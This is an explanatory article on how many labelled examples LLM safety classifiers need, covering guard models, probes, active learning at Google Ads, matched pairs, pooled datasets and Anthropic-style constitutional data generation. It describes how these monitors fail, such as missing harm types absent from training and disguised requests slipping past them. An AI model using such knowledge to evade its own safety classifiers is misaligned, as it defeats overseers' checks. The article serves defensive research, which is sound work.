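# How much labelled data safety classifiers need, and what small datasets miss

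## What safety classifiers are and what they learn from labelled examples

A safety classifier is a model that reads text and decides whether it is harmful. The text may be a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a whole conversation. Companies place classifiers around large language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's text, as a check that does not depend on the language model behaving well. An input classifier can stop a request before the language model processes it. An output classifier can catch harmful content produced in response to a request that seemed harmless. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives the example of a media agent that receives a benign prompt and still produces an inappropriate image.

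Most safety classifiers learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples, which are texts that an expert, a paid rater or another model has judged. Researchers disagree about how many examples a good classifier needs. Published training sets range from fewer than a hundred examples to more than a million, with good results at both ends. The number matters because expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, and because a classifier trained without examples of some kind of harm may miss it without anyone noticing.

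### Four forms of classifier

The most common form is the guard model, which screens prompts and replies in a running system. Developers make one by fine-tuning a language model or a text encoder (a model that represents text without generating any). Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which has seven billion parameters, and many later guards follow the same pattern. Guards can be much smaller. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), built on a text encoder, has 0.3 billion parameters and handles up to 16 times as much text per second as guards that write out their verdicts.

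A safety judge scores whether a reply is harmful, usually so that researchers can evaluate another model. Fine-tuned judges are trained the same way as guard models and differ mainly in how they are used. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on five benchmarks of harmful replies, and the judge MD-Judge scored within a point of the guard model WildGuard. Speed matters more for a guard model because it delays every message it checks. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's account of its own guard models, suggests larger models for judging and smaller ones for live filtering.

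A probe is an even smaller classifier, often a single layer of weights. Its input is the activations of the model it monitors, which are the internal numbers that model already computes as it reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes began as a diagnostic tool for researchers studying what information a model's layers hold, and came to be used in safety monitoring. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

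The remaining form needs no labelled examples from the developer. A general model receives a written policy in its prompt and returns a verdict, as two of OpenAI's open models did in tests by Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a hybrid, in which the company fine-tuned those same models to reason about and apply whatever policy a developer supplies with each request.

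### From a policy to a verdict

Llama Guard's training followed the usual sequence. Inan and colleagues began with a policy of six harm categories (violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning) and defined what counts as harmful in each. Some of these rules would be hard to guess from the category's name. For instance, when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply that doesn't link to health resources counts as harmful, even if it is supportive.

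The team took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected, and an internal Llama model wrote replies to them, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team, specialists who deliberately look for a system's failures, read the resulting 13,997 pairs. They labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. A random three quarters of the pairs went into training and the rest into evaluation.

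Fine-tuning took 500 steps, about one pass through the training data. At each step, the model receives the policy and some conversations and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct label more probable. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that label. The loss is 0.69 for a coin-flip guess (p = 0.5), 0.01 for a confident right answer (p = 0.99) and 4.6 for a confident wrong one (p = 0.01).

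A safety classifier outputs a score. Llama Guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model that answers yes-or-no questions about content. Its score is exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)), where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw outputs for the two answers. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Shieldstral uses a threshold of 0.5 for everything. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has a separate threshold for each label, which is lower in high-risk categories to catch more harm and higher where most requests are legitimate.

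OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Llama Guard, however, receives the policy as part of its input. To train the model to use the policy, its developers deleted random categories from the text during training. When they deleted the category that an example violated, they relabelled the example "safe".

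Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns the policy's writers never had in mind. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes this problem in a guard model that scores a chatbot's reply token by token. Of the 144,721 unsafe replies in the first training set, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. When the team tested it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. The training set held 478,532 labelled replies but lacked cases in which the prompt suggested one label and the reply deserved the other. The team wrote another 106,043 replies based on the guard's errors, trained a copy of the guard on them and averaged the two models, which cut false alarms by 38%.

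All these classifiers start from a pretrained model, which has already learnt to predict text from an enormous unlabelled corpus. This is the main reason a few thousand labels can teach them so much. A classifier trained from scratch would have to learn from the labels alone what words mean, how negation works, and how a recipe for poison differs from a news report about a poisoning. A pretrained model already represents many such distinctions, so the labels only need to show which of them matter for the policy. In HaloGuard 2.0, only the final layer of about 2,000 weights starts untrained, on top of a model with 0.8 billion. Training then adjusts the rest of the model as well, whereas training a probe leaves the underlying model unchanged.

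The closest experimental evidence comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who trained probes on synthetic data (examples written by a model) and then added conversations from the settings where the probes would run. Adding as few as 32 of these conversations brought a significant improvement. The experiment does not measure how many labels pretraining saves, because all the classifiers it compared used pretrained models. Rules specific to one policy, like Llama Guard's rule about health resources, have to come from labels or from the policy text, because pretraining cannot supply them.

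### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can miss harm or flag something harmless, and the common metrics weigh the two errors differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a small example. Two of its authors labelled 200 chatbot replies without seeing any automatic verdict and settled their disagreements. They then compared their labels with the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used as a safety judge.

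| | Humans: unsafe | Humans: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Judge: safe | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier catches, here 99 of 112, or 88%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it wrongly flags, here 1 of 88, or 1.1%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, here 99 of 100. F1, which is 0.93 for this judge, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are high.

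Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. The judge and the humans agree on 186 of the 200 replies, or 93%, but a judge that flagged half the replies at random would agree with them on 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between people varies widely. The two annotators in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) agreed on 182 of 183 unsafe-or-safe verdicts, a kappa of 0.963. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used three annotators for each item of a test set that includes disguised requests. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies.

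All of these figures depend on where the threshold is set. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Computing it properly requires scores, which the table doesn't include. Using only the verdicts, and counting ties as half, gives 0.94. A classifier with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at strict thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set to allow a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

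Strict thresholds matter because harmful requests can be very rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 harmful requests but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right, and F1 is 0.15. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the same classifier would score an F1 of about 0.95. In ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts, roughly 7% of prompts are toxic. If the same share of requests were harmful, more than 98% of the classifier's flags would be right.

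*HaloGuard 1.0* reports 90.5% recall and a 4.3% false-positive rate for its smaller model across seven benchmarks. At that false-positive rate, the same million requests would produce about 43,000 false flags. The rate on everyday traffic may well be lower, since benchmarks often include hard negatives (harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones), but we can't tell how much lower from the benchmark figures.

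### Whose labels, and how many

Experts labelled the data for Llama Guard. Crowd labels come from paid raters without special training. Usually several raters label each example, and the majority decides. Google used three raters and a majority vote for ShieldGemma. A detailed written policy keeps crowd raters consistent.

Labels from models are the cheapest and allow the largest training sets. Rao and colleagues had language models write most of their prompts and replies to fit intended labels, and used GPT-4 to check and correct those labels. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 92% of verdicts for prompts but only 82% for replies. It is easy to lose track of where labels came from when datasets reuse each other's data. Liu and colleagues describe their source data as mainly human-annotated, yet 68% of their examples come from the WildGuard training set, in which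 only about 11% of items come from earlier collections that human annotators wrote.

"Number of labels" is also ambiguous. For Llama Guard, it could mean the 13,997 examples, the almost 56,000 annotations (four per example), or the 6,769 harmful prompts. For self-harm, it could mean all 89 prompts or the about 67 that would have been in the training portion. The last figure is the most relevant to how well the guard handles self-harm.

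Large totals can count the same content more than once. The 54.1 million samples in *Shieldstral* include each piece of content once for every question about it, and repeat some harmful items several times with the question reworded. HaloGuard 1.0 counts each translation of a prompt separately, and 35% of all its records are harmful. HaloGuard 2.0's training converts a single verdict on a reply into a label for every token.

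The table below counts only training examples. The total of 92,000 often given for WildGuardMix, for instance, also includes 5,299 human-labelled test items.

| Training set | Date | Training examples | Kind of label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | about 10,500 | expert | Inan and colleagues |
| WildGuardMix | June 2024 | 86,759 | mostly model-given | Rao and colleagues |
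| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 10,500 | three raters, majority vote | *ShieldGemma* |
| GuardReasoner | January 2025 | 127,544 | inherited from four earlier sets | Liu and colleagues |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | July 2026 | 1,227,290 | model-given | *HaloGuard 1.0* |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (English) | November 2026 | 584,575 | model-given | Lenin and colleagues |

There are three competing views on how many labelled examples a safety classifier needs. The first, which draws on an experiment at Google Ads, is that a few hundred are enough if experts label the examples on which the current model is least certain. The second, held by builders of large corpora, is that a classifier needs hundreds of thousands, because harmful requests vary in topic, wording, language and disguise more than any small set can cover. The third, held by advocates of models that read a written policy, is that the policy can replace most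 labels, although OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard.

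## The view that a few hundred expert labels are enough

The argument for small training sets depends on pretraining. If a pretrained model can already tell a threat from a joke, it only needs labels to learn which content a particular policy prohibits.

In an idealised case, ten labels could be enough. Suppose a model can rank 1,000 advertisements from least to most like clickbait, and the only unknown is the point in the ranking where the policy starts to forbid them. An expert labels the advertisement in the middle, which rules out half the possible cut-offs. Each further label, if placed in the middle of the remaining range, halves it again, so ten labels are enough to find the cut-off, because 2^10 is 1,024. Labelling randomly chosen advertisements would narrow the range far more slowly, since most of them are a long way from the cut-off. Real policies have several rules, models rank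 some examples wrongly, and experts disagree about cases near the line. These complications raise the number of labels a team needs, and the dispute is about how much.

### What models represent before any labels

The most direct evidence comes from probes, which leave the underlying model unchanged. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks, using probes that read only the last layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained 55 probes, each on one narrow kind of harm, using only 10 harmful prompts and 10 ordinary instructions per probe. Accuracy was high in both a Llama and a Qwen model, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only a tenth of the data was used for testing, about two prompts per probe, and ordinary instructions are easy to tell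 apart from harmful requests.

Harmless prompts that sound harmful are a harder test. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of them, and a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. The probes did keep their accuracy when the researchers moved them from a base model to two models developed from it, so they were detecting something stable across those models.

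*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) points to a statistical problem with small datasets. It trained its probes on 450 English examples, each with 3,584 or 4,096 activation values. With so many more values than examples, many boundaries fit the training data, and the labels alone can't determine which is right. When the harmless examples were hard negatives, the models' representations of harm also held up less well in languages with fewer resources.

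The premise is therefore only partly true. Pretrained models separate harmful text from ordinary text well, but they are much less reliable at separating it from harmless text that resembles it. A small training set is needed mainly for those close cases.

### Eighty examples and a 62-billion-parameter model

Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google made an early version of the argument in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023). They proposed that a small forum could build a classifier for its own policy in a day and revise it whenever the policy changed. They used prompt-tuning, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains only a short sequence of artificial tokens placed before the text. Most of their experiments with PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, used 10 such tokens of 8,192 numbers each, or 81,920 trainable numbers. They chose this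 method partly because fine-tuning large models on small datasets can lead to overfitting, where a model memorises the training examples and does badly on new ones.

The experiments used seven datasets: five of offensive dialogue, one of news-site comments with seven labels such as "hostile" and "sarcastic", and one of 150 answers to controversial questions, which experts rated for neutrality and two other qualities. The team trained on samples of 10 to 2,000 examples and repeated each run with different random samples. It compared the results with those of few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of examples in PaLM's prompt and involves no training; Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier; and BERT, a much smaller text encoder that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on full datasets. The table gives F1 scores on the dialogue sets by number of training examples. T5 XXL is an 11-billion-parameter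 model.

| Test set | PaLM, 6 or 12 in prompt | PaLM, 80 | PaLM, 2,000 | T5 XXL, 80 | T5 XXL, 2,000 | BERT, 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single remarks | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Remarks written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Longer conversations | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Bot conversations, last two turns | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.20 | n/a |
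| Bot conversations, last four turns | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.44 | n/a |

With 80 examples, PaLM beat BERT on two of the three datasets where the two can be compared and came within a point on the third. On the seven comment labels, where BERT had about 44,000 training examples, PaLM scored higher on three, the same on one and lower on three. It beat the crowd workers' baseline on all seven. With 2,000 examples, PaLM beat BERT in every comparison.

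These results are impressive for 80 labels, but BERT is a far weaker model, so the comparison mixes the effects of model size and data. Giving PaLM 2,000 examples instead of 80 added 5 to 14 points on every dialogue set. T5 XXL mostly failed with 80 examples, and Mozes and colleagues concluded that larger models need much less data for prompt-tuning.

The figure of 80 also excludes the 500 labelled examples that the team used, for the dialogue and comment datasets, to decide which version of each trained prompt to keep. Including them brings the total to 580. Half of the training examples were positive, but fewer than 10% of the comments had any given unhealthy attribute, so someone labelling comments at random would have to read more than 400 to find 40 positive ones. Several hundred labels is still a small number, and it fits the view better than 80 does.

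Smaller models can manage with a similar number of examples when the task is easier. Google's *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* (2024), a public tutorial, fine-tunes a two-billion-parameter model to detect hate speech in YouTube and Reddit comments. The model reaches an F1 of 0.80 with 200 examples and 0.84 with 800, while its AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.88.

A handful of examples is usually too few. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) took a version of PaLM 62B already trained on some rules and gave it five random examples of a new one. In a moral-judgement task, prompt-tuning on five examples of a rule about harm raised F1 only from 31.0 to 31.6. Adding the 100 most similar examples from the existing rules raised it to 38.4, while adding 100 random examples instead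 left it at 31.5. Prompt-tuning results also depended on which five examples were used, but adding the similar examples largely removed that dependence.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses a systematic procedure to choose which examples to label, rather than relying on luck. A team trains a classifier on a few labelled examples, runs it on a large unlabelled pool, sends the most informative examples to annotators, retrains and repeats. The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples with the least certain predictions. It goes back at least to *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994), which found that it sharply reduced the amount of text people had to label.

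Examples the model is unsure about are more useful for training than those it confidently gets right, because they produce larger gradients under cross-entropy loss. When the model gives the correct label a probability of p, the gradient with respect to its raw score has size 1 − p. This is 0.01 for an example the model gets right with p = 0.99, and 0.5, fifty times as much, for one on which it is undecided. A wrong label on an undecided example produces an equally large gradient in the wrong direction, so uncertainty sampling depends on accurate labels for the examples people find hardest to label. An example the model gets confidently wrong would produce the largest gradient, but uncertainty sampling won't find it, because the model appears as sure as when it is right.

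Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, measured how much labelling could be avoided in abusive language detection. They hid the labels on a set of labelled Wikipedia comments and tweets, and revealed each label only when the procedure selected that example. Each pool held 20,000 texts. A small pretrained encoder started with 20 examples and received 50 more at a time. It needed 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the F1 score it got from training on the whole pool. In the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, training on no more than 2,000 selected examples gave an F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.807 for the whole pool.

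Much of this efficiency came from pretraining, since the encoder also did well on randomly chosen examples. In the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, choosing the examples the model was least certain about saved 100 to 150 labels in reaching the 90% mark. The benefit over random choice was larger when abuse was rarer. One reason Kirk and colleagues found is that the least certain examples included far more abuse than the pool did, so the training set moved towards an even balance. Their experiment can't separate the value of informative examples from the value of having more abusive ones. The abuse in both datasets was mostly explicit, which makes it easier to learn from a few examples.

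### The Google Ads method

The best-known recent result for the view comes from Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a form of active learning for finding unsafe advertisements. It works in five steps:

1. A language model without fine-tuning reads a description of the forbidden content, such as a definition of clickbait, and labels a large pool of advertisements. Fewer than 1% of advertisements in live traffic are clickbait, and this first model misses many of them.
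2. An algorithm groups the advertisements labelled clickbait into clusters of similar items. It clusters the ones labelled benign separately.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign cluster, the model may be confusing the two. The method takes pairs of advertisements from the overlap that lie closest together but have different labels. If there are too many for the experts to review, it favours pairs that cover more of the pool.
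4. Experts label the selected advertisements. A random part of their labels goes into fine-tuning, and the rest goes into evaluation.
5. The fine-tuned model replaces the first one and the loop repeats. It ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when agreement stops rising.

Krause and Chang tried this on two tasks of different difficulty with two versions of Gemini Nano, Google's family of small models. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. The agreement figures in the table are Cohen's kappa, and each model's score is its agreement with experts.

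| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled examples for fine-tuning | about 400 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled examples for evaluation | about 250 | about 150 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
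| 3.25B model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The 3.25-billion-parameter model improved by 56% on the easier task and 65% on the harder one. These gains closed 44% and 27%, respectively, of the gap between the crowd-trained model and the experts' agreement with one another. Every model stopped improving well below the experts' level.

The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to production systems with larger models, for which Google gives no scores. In the experiments, the training set shrank from 100,000 examples to between 250 and 450, a factor of roughly 220 to 400. Krause and Chang give both 400 and 450 for the easier task. With the evaluation labels included, the totals are about 650 advertisements for the easier task and 400 for the harder one. Pairs of experts rated the examples, so the number of individual judgements was about twice as high.

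### What could explain the gain

For the larger model, the expert-labelled set clearly outperformed 100,000 crowd labels on this test. Experts replaced crowd workers, borderline examples replaced a broader sample, and the share of harmful examples rose from about 5% to about 40%. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them was responsible.

The expert sets contained 100 to 160 harmful examples (40% of 250 to 400), while the crowd sets contained about 5,000 each (5% of 100,000), so a larger number of harmful examples can't explain the expert sets' better results. Their share could still matter a great deal, because a model trained on data that is 95% benign tends to call most things benign, which would hurt it on a test set where 40% of examples are harmful. Such a model might rank the advertisements quite well but have the wrong threshold. Kappa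 can't distinguish a wrong threshold from poor ranking. AUROC could, but Krause and Chang don't report it.

Training on a subset of the crowd labels with 40% harmful examples would have tested the effect of balance, and training on expert labels for randomly chosen advertisements would have tested the effect of selection. The easiest control would have needed no new labels, because Krause and Chang had crowd labels for the full expert-labelled set, which they used to compute the 0.59 and 0.41 in the table. They could have trained a model on the same few hundred advertisements with the crowd labels instead of the expert labels, but they report no such run.

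The test set also favoured the new method. Krause and Chang evaluated the crowd-label condition on the expert-labelled set too, which the selection procedure had filled with borderline cases. Models trained on expert labels had already been trained on cases of this kind. None of the scores come from ordinary traffic, where harmful advertisements are rare and false positives matter most. The crowd workers' agreement with experts was also measured on borderline cases, so it probably understates the quality of the 100,000 labels as a whole.

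The failure of the 1.8-billion-parameter model and T5 XXL's poor results with 80 examples are both consistent with the premise that labels can only pick out distinctions a model already represents. But the small model scored poorly with either kind of label, so its failure is weak evidence about expert labels in particular. The two-billion-parameter model in the Gemma tutorial learnt to detect hate speech from 200 examples, which suggests that the minimum model size depends on how difficult the policy is.

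In Krause and Chang's experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when pairwise agreement is above 0.8. Agreement on their harder task was slightly lower, at 0.78, and the larger model still improved, so the threshold seems to be a rule of thumb. Agreement on many safety policies would be far below 0.8, as it was among WildGuard's annotators.

A more serious weakness, in my reading of the design, would be hard to see in the reported scores.

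An advertisement reaches the experts only if it lies close to one with the opposite label. If the first model confidently labels a whole type of harmful advertisement as benign, and labels nothing similar as harmful, no clusters overlap there and the experts never see that type. The evaluation examples come from the same selection, so missing that type would not lower the kappa. Adding a random sample of the pool to the evaluation set would give some protection, though a small sample could still miss a rare type.

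Krause and Chang promised a further post on how to reach such high label quality. Google does not appear to have published it, and no outside group appears to have replicated the experiment.

### A test that separates the causes

The closest thing to a controlled test is *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), in which Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They varied the source of the labels, the choice of examples and the number of labels separately. They used four text encoders and repeated each run ten times.

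With up to 530 labels, none of four active-learning strategies reliably beat choosing examples at random. The most consistent strategy, which picks the examples with the most uncertain verdicts, averaged an F1 of 0.658 over the whole run with human labels, against 0.647 for random sampling. With 3,800 labels each, classifiers trained on verdicts from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, matched or slightly beat those trained on human verdicts. Increasing the number of labels helped more. On three of the four encoders, classifiers trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels beat those trained on the 3,800 human labels, and the larger set cost $28 instead of $316.

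This is evidence against the general rule that a few well-chosen labels beat many cheap ones, but it doesn't refute the Google result. A language model had already filtered the TikTok pool to comments about immigration, about 22% of which were hostile. That left few rare examples for active learning to find. In Google's traffic, by contrast, under 1% of advertisements were clickbait. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest that selection helps most when harm is rare.

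The study didn't train on expert labels either. A single crowd worker labelled each of the 3,800 training comments, and on comments with several raters, agreement beyond chance was only 0.43 to 0.49. Agreement had been even lower, at 0.175, in a pilot with one overall question, so the team instead asked whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration and, separately, whether it portrayed them negatively. Asking clearer questions may cost less than hiring more senior annotators as a way to improve labels, at least up to a point. It is unclear whether a few hundred labels with agreement above 0.8 would have beaten the 24,774 from GPT-5.2.

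### Making matched pairs

Google's method searches a pool for similar examples with opposite labels. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) instead created such pairs of images. They started with unsafe images and written explanations of what made each one unsafe. GPT-4o wrote an instruction to remove only that feature, and an image-editing model carried it out. GPT-4o then answered about five yes-or-no questions to check that the edit had removed the feature and left the rest of the image unchanged.

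The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the remainder by hand, so about 22 in every 100 were kept. This left 1,510 pairs, each with an unsafe image and its safe counterpart.

The twins help because small training sets often contain coincidental patterns. If most of the unsafe images in a set of 20 happen to be dark, a classifier can do well by treating darkness as a sign of harm. A safe twin that is just as dark removes that shortcut. Minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, do the same for text classifiers.

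Helbling and colleagues tested the idea on probes that read the output of image encoders, with 2 to 32 training images per class. Adding the safe twins improved both F1 and AUROC. The test images came from the original dataset, not the edited pairs, so this comparison avoids the main problem with Google's test set. A smaller problem is that the team added the twins to the existing training images, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

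The pairs are also a harder test than the original dataset. All eight vision-language models that the team tried were less accurate on them, even with the full policy in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68% to 63%. The models' most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe.

Matched pairs reduce the number of labels a classifier needs for harms the team already knows about. They can't extend its coverage to new harms, because every pair starts with an unsafe image that someone has found and explained.

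## The view that safety classifiers need hundreds of thousands of examples

A few hundred labels may be enough for one narrow rule, such as Google's ban on clickbait, but people who build large training sets are usually trying to cover many kinds of harm at once. Anyone trying to get past a classifier will look for the kind of harm it handles worst, so a high average score offers little protection if the classifier does badly on one kind. No team of experts could label examples of every combination of harms, so supporters of this view accept cheaper labels in order to cover more of them.

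*HaloGuard 1.0* divides harm into 2,416 subcategories. At 100 examples each, a training set would need 241,600 harmful examples, plus harmless ones. The actual dataset has more than a million records but still averages fewer than 90 harmful English examples per subcategory, and about two in each other language.

Counted this way, the two views are closer than their totals suggest. Google's expert-labelled sets held 100 to 160 harmful advertisements for a single policy, not far from HaloGuard's English figure for a single subcategory. The disagreement is about how much training on one kind of harm helps a classifier detect another. If it helps a lot, most of the million records are redundant.

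### Pooling public datasets

The quickest way to get a large training set is to combine existing ones. For GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues combined four datasets and had GPT-4o write out the reasoning that leads to each label, which produced about 460,000 reasoning steps.

They also trained models on smaller combinations and concluded that more data improves performance. The sizes they list match the full set minus one source each time, so the experiment mainly measures what each source contributes. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for detecting harmful prompts, by model size.

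| Training data | Examples | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 127,544 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Without ToxicChat | 124,743 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Without Aegis | 116,746 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Without BeaverTails | 100,358 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.8 |

Leaving out BeaverTails, the largest of the three datasets, lowered scores by 2.3 to 2.5 points. But the value of a dataset evidently depends on more than its size. In two of the three models, leaving out Aegis lowered scores less than leaving out ToxicChat, even though Aegis supplied almost four times as many examples.

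Combining the datasets gave no clear benefit when the models trained on labels alone. Liu and colleagues started with WildGuard's training set and added the other three sources, about 43,000 more examples. Average F1 across three tasks rose from 74.3 to 74.7 in the smallest model, but fell from 73.6 to 72.7 in the middle one and from 78.9 to 67.5 in the largest. Most of that last drop came from one task, recognising when a chatbot has refused a request. Including GPT-4o's reasoning with the combined data helped far more than adding examples had, raising the averages to between 81.0 and 83.3.

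Larger pools also mix labels made under conflicting rules. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, dealt with this. The team collected 1,918,565 examples and had a language model, GLM-5.1, label each one again. They kept an example if the new verdict matched the original label. Otherwise, GLM-5.1 gave three more verdicts. If all three agreed on a new label, experts either accepted it or discarded the example. If the three verdicts were split, the example became "borderline". This process kept 1,121,574 examples, or 58% of the pool. Balancing the mix of verdicts and harm categories then reduced the training set to 811,897.

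The experts saw only the cases in which the model firmly disagreed with the original label, so they would have missed any error that the two shared. Such errors are most likely where another language model supplied the original label. The pool was also narrower than its size suggests. Only 10,972 of the final examples (1.35%) are harmful prompts that use a technique to get past a safeguard, although such prompts are a large part of the argument for large datasets.

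DT-Guard's experiments varied the training method but not the amount of data. The first version of the guard, with four billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.851. Labels for the user's intent, written reasoning for borderline cases and further training on examples the guard got wrong raised this to 0.878.

### Generating examples from a written constitution

A pooled dataset contains only what earlier researchers happened to collect. The alternative is to write a constitution, a list of what is and is not allowed, and have a language model produce examples for every item on it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used this method at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The pipeline has six steps:

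1. The team writes the constitution. In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful side covers topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals. The harmless side has three parts: legitimate chemistry, harms that this policy doesn't cover (such as phishing) and everyday topics (such as gardening).
2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests for every category, and then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out any refusals that slip in.
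3. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them and adding known disguises, alone or in combination. The meaning stays the same, so each new version keeps its label.
4. A model writes further disguised requests, based on descriptions of known attacks.
5. The team adds a pool of harmless conversations from contractors to hold down false positives.
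6. An input classifier and an output classifier train on the result. The output classifier reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and estimates at every token whether the full reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

As in HaloGuard 2.0, a single verdict on a reply provides a training signal at every token. The method is also quick to update, because when testing exposed a weakness, the team could change the constitution and generate new data without collecting any by hand.

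Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on disguised requests, including some with disguises absent from training. The share that the system blocked rose from 14% to 95%. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic still generates its training data this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system flags only 0.05% of real traffic.

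HaloGuard 1.0 extends the method from one kind of weapon to 29 broad areas of harm. For each harmful subcategory, the constitution lists the innocent requests a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. The entry for arson, for example, includes fire investigation and fire-science education. A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless twin together. The two share a topic and similar vocabulary but differ in purpose. The pipeline applies the same disguises to both twins, so a classifier can't infer the label from the disguise alone.

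Each language needs the same balance of harmful and harmless prompts. In an early version, the team translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learnt to treat unfamiliar scripts as a sign of harm. It confidently flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. The released version includes translations of both the harmful prompts and their harmless twins in 46 languages.

| Kind of record | Records | Share |
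|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless text | 216,137 | 17.2% |
| Total | 1,259,451 | 100% |

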